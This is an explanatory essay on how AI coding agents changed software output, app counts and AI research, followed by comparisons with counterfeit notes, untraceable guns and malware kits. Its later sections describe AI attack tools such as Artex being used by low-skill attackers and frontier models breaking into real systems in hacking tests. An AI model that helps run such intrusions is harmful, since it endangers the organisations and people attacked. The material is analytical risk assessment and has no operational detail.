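Coding agents that work beside a developer, including Claude Code and a new mode of Copilot, followed in early 2025. The developer describes a task, such as adding a search box to a website. The agent finds the right files, edits them, runs the program to check that the box works and corrects its mistakes, while the developer watches and approves the changes.

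By May 2025 GitHub and OpenAI also offered agents that work alone. A developer can assign a task to GitHub's agent as she would to a colleague, and later gets a pull request to accept, correct or reject. The last two generations of tools now overlap, since Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way, depending on how large a task the developer hands over and how closely she supervises.

### Seventeen times the code, 30% more releases

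Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers who took up AI coding tools in 2022 or 2025. They identified Claude Code users by a settings file the tool reads, and Codex users by a label it puts on its work. They matched each one with a developer who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks and had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier.

The study went back a year for its comparison group because by 2025 many developers were using AI without leaving any public sign of it. Including them would have made the estimated effect too small. The study matched on the date because people often try a new tool when they are busy, and would have written more code that month anyway.

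The table gives the rise in weekly output about six months after a developer started using each tool. A commit is a saved set of changes with a short description, and a release is a numbered version that a developer publishes for others to use.

| | Autocomplete | Agents beside a developer | Agents working alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 times the old level |
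| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 1.3 times |

The last column adds up the three effects. A developer who uses all three generations makes about 180% more commits, works on 50% more projects and publishes 30% more releases. The agents that work alone cannot publish a release themselves, so they have no figure in the last row.

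The autocomplete estimate agrees with a randomised trial of 4,867 developers at three large companies. Developers given autocomplete completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*). The rise for agents could partly reflect developers adopting tools in busy periods, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect. Developers who took up Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, made 23% more commits. Some of that increase may be due to Docker itself, so adopting tools in busy periods probably accounts for no more than about a fifth of the 109% rise for agents.

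These figures mostly describe the agents of 2025, which have improved since. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025.

The 180% also overstates the growth in total work. It is an average of individual percentage changes, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. Agents that work beside a developer raised commits by 217% for the least active quarter of developers and by 62% for the most active quarter. Applying each quarter's percentage to its average output gives a rise of about 70% in total commits. The most active quarter's share of commits falls only from 77% to 74%, so among existing developers the tools hardly changed who writes the code.

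This calculation leaves out newcomers. Demirer and colleagues excluded people with no earlier commits, because many open an account just to try a tool. For releases, they could include only developers who had published something in the 11 weeks before adoption, since a percentage rise from zero is undefined. That left 2,800 of the study's approximately 17,300 Claude Code users. Someone who published her first program with Claude Code's help would not count, although new makers like her are the people most likely to change what kinds of software get built.

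### The ceiling on one layer

To explain why so much code led to so few releases, Demirer and colleagues treat software as a stack of six layers, from lines of code up through files, commits, pull requests and projects to releases. At each layer a developer combines what has come up from the layer below with fresh effort, such as checking that the files fit together or deciding that a version is ready. AI multiplies the material coming up. If the human effort at that layer stays fixed, the layer's output is multiplied by

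(0.75/A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here A is the factor by which the material from below has grown. The weights are 0.75 on that material and 0.25 on human effort. The cube comes from the exponent (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the estimated elasticity of substitution. The table also gives the result for an elasticity of 0.5.

| Growth in AI-made input (A) | Output at an elasticity of 0.25 | Output at an elasticity of 0.5 |
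|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.43 times | 1.6 times |
| 3 times | 1.53 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 1.59 times | 3.1 times |
| Unlimited | 1.59 times | 4 times |

As A grows, the first term in the bracket shrinks towards zero, but the 0.25 stays. Doubling the code gives 1.43 times the output, and unlimited code gives only 1.59 times. As with the restaurant kitchen, the gain depends heavily on the elasticity.

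Demirer and colleagues chose the weight and the elasticity to fit the autocomplete results, assuming that both are the same at every layer. From the 228% rise in lines, the formula gives 54% more files, 30% more commits, 19% more pull requests, 13% more projects and 9% more releases. All of these except the pull request figure are within about six percentage points of the measured rise. That is a good fit for a model with two fitted numbers, but the researchers call the model highly stylised and don't claim to have found the true production process.

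Applied to all five steps, the formula implies that even unlimited code would raise releases by only 9.5%, hardly more than the 9.1% it gives for autocomplete. If that is right, the first generation of tools had already delivered nearly all the gains possible from writing code faster. For agents working beside a developer, the formula predicts 32% more commits and 9% more releases, but the measured rises were 109% and 20%. The agents did better because they also helped at higher layers.

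The assumption most likely to fail is that human effort stays fixed, because a developer who types less has more time to review. If she put 25% more effort into a layer, its ceiling would rise by 25%, from 1.59 to 1.98. The ceiling would rise further if agents took over some of the reviewing, and there would be no ceiling if they could do all of it. In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer advises companies to look for the steps where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help.

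A shift in the kinds of software being built could also explain why releases grew more slowly than commits. A developer who writes a script to rename her own photographs has no reason to publish a numbered version of it. The combined figures imply about 2.2 times as many commits per release as before. Each release may now contain more work, or more of the work may go into programs that nobody meant to publish. The counts fit either explanation, though the 50% rise in projects suggests that much of the extra code went into software already under way.

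### More apps but not more use

Totals for all of GitHub support the same conclusion. New public projects and accepted pull requests per month grew steadily from 2019 to 2024. Both jumped above that trend in early 2025, pull requests by more. By early 2026, more than 5% of all public commits carried Claude Code's signature, and its actual share was probably higher because developers often submit its work under their own names.

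Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four online stores. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone and iPad apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New apps on Google's store fell from over 120,000 a month in 2020 to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from 5,000 a month to 13,000. That rise began in 2024, before coding agents arrived, possibly because an extension is small enough for autocomplete to make a difference. The number of new programs on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not increase.

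Market research firms give similar figures for Apple. Sensor Tower counted 235,800 new apps in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (quoted in Tilley, 2026, *The Vibe Coding Effect?*).

The recent boom in new apps is less remarkable beside the figures for 2016, when developers had no AI coding tools. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) gives more than a million new apps for 2016, 474,000 for 2018 and 557,000 for 2025. Appfigures attributes the fall after 2016 to crowded categories and the difficulty of getting noticed. The number of new apps therefore depends on what developers hope to gain as well as on what an app costs to build.

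Total use of new apps and browser extensions doesn't seem to have grown. Demirer and colleagues added up how much each month's new apps were used in their first three months, measured by ratings on Apple's store and by downloads on Google's and Chrome's. The totals for Apple and Google were about the same in 2025 as in 2024, and Chrome's kept falling. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

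The study offers two explanations for why use hasn't kept up with the number of new apps, but its data can't separate them. The extra apps may be worse, because AI makes it easy to produce something that barely works, while testing and improving it still takes a person. Or the apps may be as good as before, but people's attention is limited, and search rankings and recommendations can't promote every new app. TechSpot (2026) reports that total App Store downloads grew by just 3% in 2025 and 2% in the first part of 2026, so new apps are competing for an audience that is hardly growing. The study covers little more than a year of coding agents, so use may still catch up.

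Demirer and colleagues also argue that the rising share of unnoticed apps rules out a gain from people moving to apps that suit them better. That conclusion seems too strong. If new apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of such apps would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Some users could have found one that suits them better, even if they spend no more time on apps. Reimers and Waldfogel's method for books, which compares the use of titles at the same rank, would be a better test.

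### Which kinds of app

These totals don't divide the new apps by purpose. Productivity apps were among the five largest categories in the first quarter of 2026, but not in the same quarter of 2024 or 2025, according to an Appfigures ranking reported in MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026). Games were still first, utilities had risen to second and lifestyle apps to third, and health and fitness was also in the top five (AI Directory, 2026).

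The cost argument would predict roughly this, because code makes up a larger share of the cost of a utility than of a game. A game also needs artwork, music and levels that are fun to play, while a utility that converts units or scans receipts is mostly code.

But a ranking is weak evidence about shares, because two categories of nearly equal size can swap places after a tiny change. Demand may also have shifted. Demirer and colleagues note that some new apps probably exist to meet demand for AI, and an app that summarises meetings with a chatbot might well be listed as a productivity app. Such an app would be new because language models can summarise, whatever it cost to write the code. Monthly counts for every category since 2020 would be better evidence, especially if they separated apps with AI features from the rest.

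The people making apps appear to have changed more clearly than the kinds of apps they make. TechSpot attributes the current surge mainly to people with little or no coding experience, who describe an app in words to services such as Replit and Bolt.new. It says professional developers drove the earlier boom. Demirer and colleagues excluded Replit from their GitHub study because its users are mostly not developers, though its apps still appear in their store counts. Neither source reports what share of new apps come from first-time makers, so the size of the change is unknown. Phillip Shoemaker, who ran the App Store until 2016, has warned that the surge could strain Apple's reviewers and let malware through.

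### Software for one person or one firm

An app that keeps the timetable for one dance school will never get ten ratings, so it looks like a failure in app store figures, though its owner may not care about ratings. Most software of this sort never reaches a store, and Demirer and colleagues say their study leaves out programs that companies write for internal use.

A method that relies on public projects identified only 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous coding agent in November 2025, according to GitHub's internal records. The other three-quarters used the agent only where outsiders can't see. Much of that hidden work is probably ordinary commercial software, so the gap doesn't measure how many private tools people made.

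Evidence on AI coding tools comes mainly from the people who make them. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025), which develops Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average they said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Their examples included interactive data dashboards, documentation, extra testing, and experiments that would have taken too long by hand. Many were small repairs that staff called papercuts, such as tidying badly organised code. Anthropic classed 8.6% of Claude Code tasks as repairs of this kind.

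The 27% figure is imprecise. According to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, people chose one of five bands, beginning with 0–20% and 20–40%. If Anthropic used the middle of each band to calculate the average, the true average could be anywhere from 17% to 37%, and the result would have been 10% even if everyone meant "none".

Taken at face value, the survey suggests that about half of the extra output was new work. Staff used Claude in 59% of their work, so the tasks that would not otherwise have been done made up about 16% of everything they did. They also reported getting 50% more done. If they finish 150 equal tasks for every 100 before, 24 of the extra 50 are marginal projects, and the other 26 would have been done eventually. This is an upper limit on the change in what gets built, because even the new work might be more of the same kind, such as a test nobody had bothered to write.

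Staff also took on work outside their own fields. One engineer who normally wrote the parts of programs that users don't see built a complex user interface, which surprised the company's designers. AI safety researchers visualized their data without asking a specialist. These were familiar kinds of work, but different people were doing them, as when the finance chief at Connecticut Mutual built his own model in VisiCalc.

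In Anthropic's usage records, new features rose from 14% to 37% of Claude Code tasks over six months, and design and planning rose from 1% to 10%. But as with Fortran's adoption figures, this shift could occur without any change in what gets built, if engineers now delegate features they used to write by hand.

The survey probably overstates what happens elsewhere. Anthropic sells Claude, its staff get new models early, and those who answered were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't. But accepted pull requests per engineer rose by 67% when Anthropic's engineers adopted Claude Code, close to the 65% that Demirer and colleagues found in outside data for agents of this type.

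### What agents do in AI research

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) sorts the work of agents used by OpenAI's researchers into six phases, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. Between January and August, agent use grew in every phase. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and kept growing. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs also grew notably, while high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what agents produced.

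Agents took over some work that colleagues used to do. Researchers posted fewer questions on one of the main internal channels for technical support, and one team ended its drop-in sessions because so few people came. The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since OpenAI's records began in January 2025. Agents may have contributed to this, but the company also had much more computing power.

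OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers where agents do well and badly, and its success figures vary greatly by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks in inference coding, which means writing the programs that serve a finished model to its users.

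This gap changes which projects are quick to do. Suppose every task takes a researcher three hours by hand, while handing it to an agent and checking the result takes 15 minutes. If the agent fails, she does the whole task herself. A check on a training run then takes her 0.88 hours on average, and a piece of serving code takes 2.5 hours. The table applies these averages to two projects of ten tasks each.

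| | By hand | With agents | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight training checks, two pieces of serving code | 30 hours | 12 hours | 2.5-fold |
| Two training checks, eight pieces of serving code | 30 hours | 22 hours | 1.4-fold |

A researcher who thought the two projects equally promising would now choose the first. Across a laboratory, research would shift towards training more variants of a model and away from finding new ways to run one. But her hours would shift towards serving code, which used to take a fifth of her time in the first project and now takes about two-fifths, because the agents have removed most of the other work. OpenAI also expects the least automatable tasks to take a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

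The tilt towards training would be smaller if computing power ran short, since more training runs need more machines. The tilt also depends on success rates staying the same as researchers delegate more. Those rates could fall, because researchers probably start with the tasks they expect agents to manage.

That choice also makes the headline result harder to interpret. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI cautions that the mix of tasks changed as well. The agents have certainly improved, but a change in the mix could raise the average by a similar amount on its own. If the two success rates above stayed constant and researchers went from delegating only serving code to delegating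 39% training checks, the average would rise from 25% to 46%.

A security restriction gives more direct evidence that OpenAI's researchers quickly shift to easier experiments when others become harder to run. On August 7 the company began requiring work on Astra, its newest model, to take place in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in a group of training workloads fell by 59%. The power going to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Astra's share therefore dropped from about 25% to 11%, while the total fell by only about 2%. The data cover one week at one company and measure machine time rather than discoveries.

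Agents are now cheap enough at OpenAI for researchers to use them freely. The Rundown AI reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, at customer prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. In October agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, though this does not measure how useful the work was. Researchers complained of "AI slop" and of the agents' poor judgement about research. When asked about specific ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Coming up with ideas may therefore not remain a human task for long.

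The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic weighted tasks by the time people spend on them and relied partly on Claude's own ratings.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models improved on tests of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI assistance probably explains most of the acceleration, though it had no comparison group, and Anthropic withheld much of the most useful evidence from publication. Researchers can also check an agent's work most easily on clearly defined tasks. If agents draw research towards problems with measurable answers, these tests would show the gains but not any neglect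 of vaguer questions.

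## Counterfeit notes, malware kits and home-made guns

The colour copiers and inkjet printers that helped small publishers also helped counterfeiters. As with newsletters and apps, more people make forged banknotes, malicious software and home-made guns when they become cheaper to make. But here the mix matters because it affects whether existing checks work. If a cheap tool lets many more people copy a fraud that shops and banks already know, their checks still work, though they have to use them more often. But nobody has a check yet for something new, even if only a few people make it.

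The best records cover forged dollars, which the Secret Service and the Federal Reserve each count separately. National counts of untraceable guns cover only seven years and depend partly on how well police report them. Counts of malware are the least useful, because one program can produce any number of different-looking files.

### Counterfeiting with a home printer

In the early 1990s most people who forged American money were professionals. The National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993) attributed 90% of fakes to lithography, which required skill, special equipment and supplies. A counterfeiter had to print a large batch to recover the investment, and large batches usually gave the Secret Service enough evidence to find the source.

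Digital printing overtook professional printing as a source of counterfeit notes within a decade. Its share of the fakes detected in the United States rose from less than 1% in 1995 to 54% in 2005, according to the National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006). By fiscal 2013 the share was nearly 60%, according to Secret Service figures in Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014).

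At first, the total value of fakes passed in the country, meaning those that someone accepted as real, stayed roughly constant at $40 million to $50 million a year, according to the National Research Council. So in the early years digital printing changed who made the fakes much more than how many there were. Some of the growth in the amateurs' share came from the loss of professional competitors, because the Secret Service was also shutting down large operations abroad, particularly in Colombia. Seizures overseas fell from $350 million in 1995 to $20 million in 2005.

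The Secret Service's 2005 figures divide counterfeit notes by maker. The last column combines notes found in the United States and abroad, and gives the share of their value that police seized before anyone spent them.

| Maker | Passed in the US | Share of value passed in the US | Share seized before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs with inkjet printers and copiers | $31.3m | 56% | 19% |
| Professionals with presses in the US | $2.3m | 4% | 79% |
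| Professionals with presses abroad | $21.2m | 38% | 38% |
| State-sponsored printers abroad | $1.4m | 2% | 51% |

Police intercepted much less of the amateurs' money because amateurs kept no stockpile. The typical amateur was about 18, worked alone, printed a few notes at a time and spent them in person or through friends. Amateurs preferred $20 notes, while professionals made most of the fake $100s.

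The change looks larger when measured by the number of counterfeiters than by the amount of counterfeit money. In 2001, 93% of the counterfeiting operations that the Secret Service shut down used digital equipment, up from less than 20% in 1995. By 2001 nearly all counterfeiters were amateurs, but even in 2005 amateurs accounted for only about half of the counterfeit money.

### Why good fakes stayed rare

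The value of counterfeit notes passed in the United States rose from $39.7 million in 2000 to $102 million in 2023, according to Secret Service figures in Judson (2025), *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*. Consumer prices rose by about three-quarters over the period, so the real increase was about 45%. The amount of American currency in circulation more than quadrupled, so fakes became rarer relative to genuine notes.

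Judson, an economist at the Federal Reserve, estimates that about $15 million in fakes is circulating in the country at any moment, or one note in 80,000. The estimate based on 2005 data was one in 10,000. Since $102 million in fakes is passed in a year, or $8.5 million a month, a stock of $15 million implies that a typical fake lasts a little under two months. Secret Service investigators find that few fakes last more than a couple of transactions.

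The Federal Reserve's counts are a rough guide to the better fakes, since its cash offices receive only notes that have already got past shops and commercial banks. They found 57 suspected fakes per million $100 notes in 1996 and 7.6 in 2023. Because there were many more $100 notes by 2023, the estimated value of these fakes in circulation was almost the same in both years, between $2.8 million and $8.5 million depending on how much currency foreigners hold. Home printers and image software improved greatly over those 27 years without any visible increase in convincing fakes.

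Cheap printing did little to reduce the other costs of a good fake. A counterfeiter still needs high-quality paper and inks, which are hard to get. Spending the notes is also hard, because a shopkeeper who has lost money to a customer will be wary of that customer. A counterfeiter with a large batch therefore has to keep finding new people to take it. Judson reports that, according to the Secret Service, making and distributing good fakes costs a lot compared with the likely profit. These costs hardly matter for low-quality fakes, which make up nearly 90% of the fake notes of $20 and below and which a person with minimal training could spot.

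The government also made convincing fakes harder to produce. The Treasury added security features when it redesigned the $100 note in 1996 and again in the generation of notes it began issuing in 2003, and it taught the public how to check them. A group of central banks developed software that recognises images of banknotes, and some makers of computers and image programs voluntarily adopted it to stop their products from copying money. Judson credits the decline partly to the new notes and to public education, though nobody has measured the effect of each step separately.

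Poor fakes can do serious damage if there are enough of them. According to the National Research Council's 2006 report, when counterfeit $100 notes in Canada reached 300 per million, as many as 11% of merchants stopped accepting $100 notes, including genuine ones.

### Untraceable guns

American gun manufacturers must put a serial number on every gun, which lets the police trace it to its first buyer. A gun assembled from a kit or made on a 3D printer usually has no number. Officials call these privately made firearms, and most other people call them ghost guns. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) asks police to report the ones they recover, and its *Privately Made Firearms* gives the totals. The totals include conversion devices, small parts that make an ordinary gun fire like a machine gun. The table compares these totals with the total number of crime guns that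 police submitted for tracing, from ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*.

| Year | Privately made guns and devices | Conversion devices among them | All crime guns traced | Privately made share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | not listed | 337,903 | 0.5% |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 365,937 | 1.6% |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 460,024 | 4.2% |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 521,559 | 5.2% |
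| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 515,121 | 5.3% |

The share rose elevenfold in six years but was still about one in nineteen at the end. Both columns depend on what police choose to report. ATF's *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms* warns that traced guns are not a random sample of the guns criminals use, and that nobody knows how many untraceable guns people have made. Some of the early growth reflects better reporting, because officers got better at recognising untraceable guns, but ATF thinks many police departments have recovered such guns without reporting them.

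People found with privately made firearms tended to be younger than those found with ordinary traced guns. Among those whose age the police recorded, 33% were under 25 in 2017–21 and 39% were in 2022–23. People aged 18 to 24 made up 33% of the 2022–23 group, compared with about 23% of people found with ordinary traced guns in 2023. This is consistent with kits helping people who would have had trouble buying from a licensed dealer, though young people may simply have liked them.

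Most of what they made was a familiar kind of weapon. Two-thirds of the items in 2022–23 were pistols, and so were three-quarters of all traced crime guns. The main difference was the missing serial number. When someone uses a kit gun instead of a stolen one, the number of armed people stays the same, but detectives have no serial number to trace. The counts don't measure how many of the owners would otherwise have been unarmed.

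The total barely changed between 2022 and 2023, but the number of conversion devices doubled while the number of guns and other parts fell 11%, from 24,308 to 21,674. The fall followed an August 2022 federal rule that required sellers to put serial numbers on gun kits and check buyers' backgrounds. In California, which passed its own laws, recoveries fell by more than 23% between 2021 and 2023, according to The Trace (2024), a news site that covers guns. The campaign group Everytown reports that police recovered 43% fewer guns made by Polymer80, the leading kit maker, in 2024 than in 2022, but more 3D-printed guns.

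Conversion devices probably did not replace kits, since the two spread in different places. California accounted for 39% of all privately made items in 2022–23 but only 3% of the conversion devices that police recovered between 2019 and 2023. Florida had the most conversion devices. A switch from kits to 3D printers is more plausible, because both let someone get a gun without a dealer. It would also weaken the rule, which regulates the companies that sell kits, since a person with a printer and a design file does not need those companies.

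The future of the ATF's ghost gun rule is uncertain. The Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 (Smoking Gun, *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Lifesaving ATF Ghost Gun Rule*), but a federal judge struck it down again in August 2026, according to the gun-control group Giffords (2026).

In November 2021, officers searching a house in Wisconsin found something closer to a new kind of weapon, a working plastic pistol that a certified airport metal detector did not register. ATF describes it as the first documented seizure of its kind. It was one of 92,702 items that police recovered over the seven years, and a tally by type would list it as one more pistol. The house also contained design files for other guns. Anyone can copy such files for free, so once one person has designed a new weapon, many others can make cheap copies without any design skill.

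### Malware kits

Malware, software written to damage or break into computers, went through this process early. By the early 1990s programmers were circulating kits that let other people assemble a virus from a menu. In February 2001 a 20-year-old Dutchman used a kit to make the Anna Kournikova worm in a few hours. It spread around the world by email disguised as a photograph of the tennis player, much as the ILOVEYOU worm had spread as a love letter the year before. Professional criminals used later kits such as Zeus, which stole bank logins. Zeus went on sale in the late 2000s, and other criminals built their own versions after its code leaked in 2011.

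Security companies count malware in two ways. A sample is a file they haven't seen before, and a family is a group of samples that share most of their code. They register hundreds of thousands of new samples a day, but criminals alter each copy automatically so that security software won't recognise it. A kit that makes a slightly different file for each of 10,000 victims adds 10,000 samples but no new families. The number of samples therefore mostly measures copying and disguise, and is a poor guide to how many new kinds of malware people have written.

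The newest kits use AI. Artex began as a free program for testing a company's own defences, with a language model choosing the steps. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints an FBI alert that attackers had been using Artex since at least August. The FBI says that Artex lets people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks on several targets at once, and that some intrusions took less than three hours from choosing a target to gaining high-level access. One set of attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people.

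The developer withdrew Artex in October 2026 after reports of its misuse, but others had already copied and modified it, and someone was selling a commercial version. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has named five other programs of the same type. A handful of designs can therefore supply thousands of attackers, even after a developer withdraws the original. Dollar forgery and gun kits were easier to restrict because they depend on paper and sellers, respectively.

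### When many weak attempts raise the worst outcome

Most of the new counterfeiters were worse at it than the old ones. A wave of amateurs makes the average attempt weaker, which lowers the danger from damage that depends on quality but not the danger of a rare disaster, which depends on the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. As with songs in the random long tail, the most extreme result depends on the number of attempts as well as their average quality.

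Suppose skilled people make 1,000 attacks a year, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 9.5%. A cheap tool then adds 20,000 attacks by novices. The table shows what happens for different levels of novice ability.

| Chance that a novice's attack causes a disaster | Average chance per attack, all attackers | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
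|---|---|---|
| No novices | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 70,000 | 26% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 175,000 | 11% |
| None | 1 in 210,000 | 9.5% |

In the second row, the average attack is one-seventh as dangerous as before, but a disaster in any one year is nearly three times as likely. In the last row, novices cause no disasters, however many there are. So the argument depends on whether a novice could cause a disaster by luck or whether that takes an ability novices lack. Amateur forgery resembles the last row, since thousands of teenagers with printers did not produce one very good fake by accident. Cyberattacks may be closer to the second row, because an unskilled attacker who tries a stolen password on enough systems may get into an important one by chance.

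If the tool instead mainly helps experts, and makes each of their 1,000 attacks five times as likely to cause a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year rises to 39%. The number of attacks stays at 1,000, so counting attacks would not reveal the added risk. This example also assumes that attacks succeed or fail independently. If they all depend on the same weakness, fixing it could stop most of them, but leaving it unfixed could let them all succeed.

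### Materials, delivery and skill

Physical weapons need more than a design. Suppose a dangerous project has four steps, and an amateur has a 10% chance of getting the design right, 5% of obtaining the materials, 20% of making the thing properly and 10% of delivering it. The chance of completing all four is one in 10,000. Even perfect advice on the design would raise it only to one in 1,000. If the advice also tripled the chance of making the thing properly, the overall chance would be three in 1,000.

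However good the advice becomes, the difficulty of obtaining materials and delivering a weapon limits the danger, which is somewhat reassuring. But the danger can still increase a lot before reaching that limit. A tenfold rise from a tiny chance of success is serious when the harm would be enormous, and more so if the tool also leads ten times as many people to try. The gain from good advice may be smaller than multiplying the chances of success at each step suggests, because that calculation assumes the steps are independent, and they probably aren't. Someone who needs help with the design is likely to be worse than average at the other steps too.

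Biological weapons are the most serious case for this argument. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that AI systems can give expert-level instructions for laboratory work. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. The review also found that it is hard to judge how far practical barriers, such as getting materials, still hold people back. Developers can test a model's knowledge fairly easily, but it is much harder to measure what a novice could achieve with it in a laboratory. They can therefore measure the first step in the example, but the other steps may limit what a novice can make.

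Malware has fewer physical limits because it needs no special materials and attackers can deliver it over the internet. But they still have to find a target with a weakness and, if they want money, turn the stolen data into cash without getting caught, just as a counterfeiter still has to spend the notes. AI helps a great deal with finding weaknesses.

### The attacks of late 2026

On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It found that programs like Artex work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It also said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, that the tools gave a typical attacker no ability he could not already have had, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.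 The attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later programs might be stealthier.

The NCSC, which receives reports from many kinds of organisation, is clearly describing copying at greater volume, but it gave no number for the rise. Three weeks earlier, when it launched its annual review, officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Both statements can be true, because victims may take weeks to discover an attack, and a marked rise may still be smaller than the surge in flaws. Without counts, nobody can say how much of the increase came from new attackers and how much from existing criminals working faster.

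American agencies described something similar. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning issued on 5 December, says that campaigns since at least October had targeted government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. An executive order tells federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The FBI did not name the attackers or announce arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The federal cybersecurity agency CISA said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

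Over the summer, some of the strongest models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, got into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. In most cases they used basic methods, such as passwords that someone had left exposed (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

### The case that novelty comes later

Attackers may be using old methods because old methods are enough, so the lack of new techniques in the NCSC's cases is weak evidence that AI cannot supply them. If organisations fix the familiar weaknesses, unknown ones will become more valuable to attackers, and some will pay for the computing power to look for them.

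Defenders are already using AI to find unknown flaws, which is good evidence that it can. Horne said that major software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The same ability would help an attacker who found a flaw first. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* quotes an NCSC official who expects this from people who are already skilled, as in the expert case in the example above.

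The models are also improving quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it planned to let anyone download. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement, although it doubled the share of tasks the model failed.

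AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company made the change amid growing fears that more autonomous AI could greatly increase hacking. Moonshot left some material out of the model's training, but a good deal of hacking ability probably comes from general programming skill, which the company wanted to keep. A determined group could also train the published model further on the missing material. The removal should therefore do more to stop novices, who will use the model as it is, than experts, so it is a better defence against copies of known attacks than against new kinds.

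The histories of notes and guns offer only a little support for the idea that new kinds of product come later. After three decades of better printers, the best fake dollars have not become more common. The undetectable pistol appeared several years after kits had made untraceable guns familiar, but police had documented only one by then. Malware lacks the physical obstacles that protected the currency, so there is little reason to assume it will follow the same course.

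### The case that defenders gain from the same tools

When a software company fixes a flaw, the fix protects every customer who installs the update, while an attacker has to break into each customer separately. If AI lets both sides find ten times as many flaws, the companies could fix all the easy ones first. Horne's figures suggest they have started to. The Treasury had a similar advantage over counterfeiters, since one new design improved every note it printed afterwards.

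The advantage is smaller in computing because thousands of organisations have to install the updates. Suppose attackers examine 5% of organisations in a year and break into 60% of those, so 3% of all organisations are broken into. If cheap tools let attackers examine half of all organisations and nobody improves their defences, that figure rises to 30%. To get back to 3%, organisations would have to cut the attackers' success rate from 60% to 6%. The NCSC's view that good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks suggests they could, but many organisations had left these weaknesses open for years.

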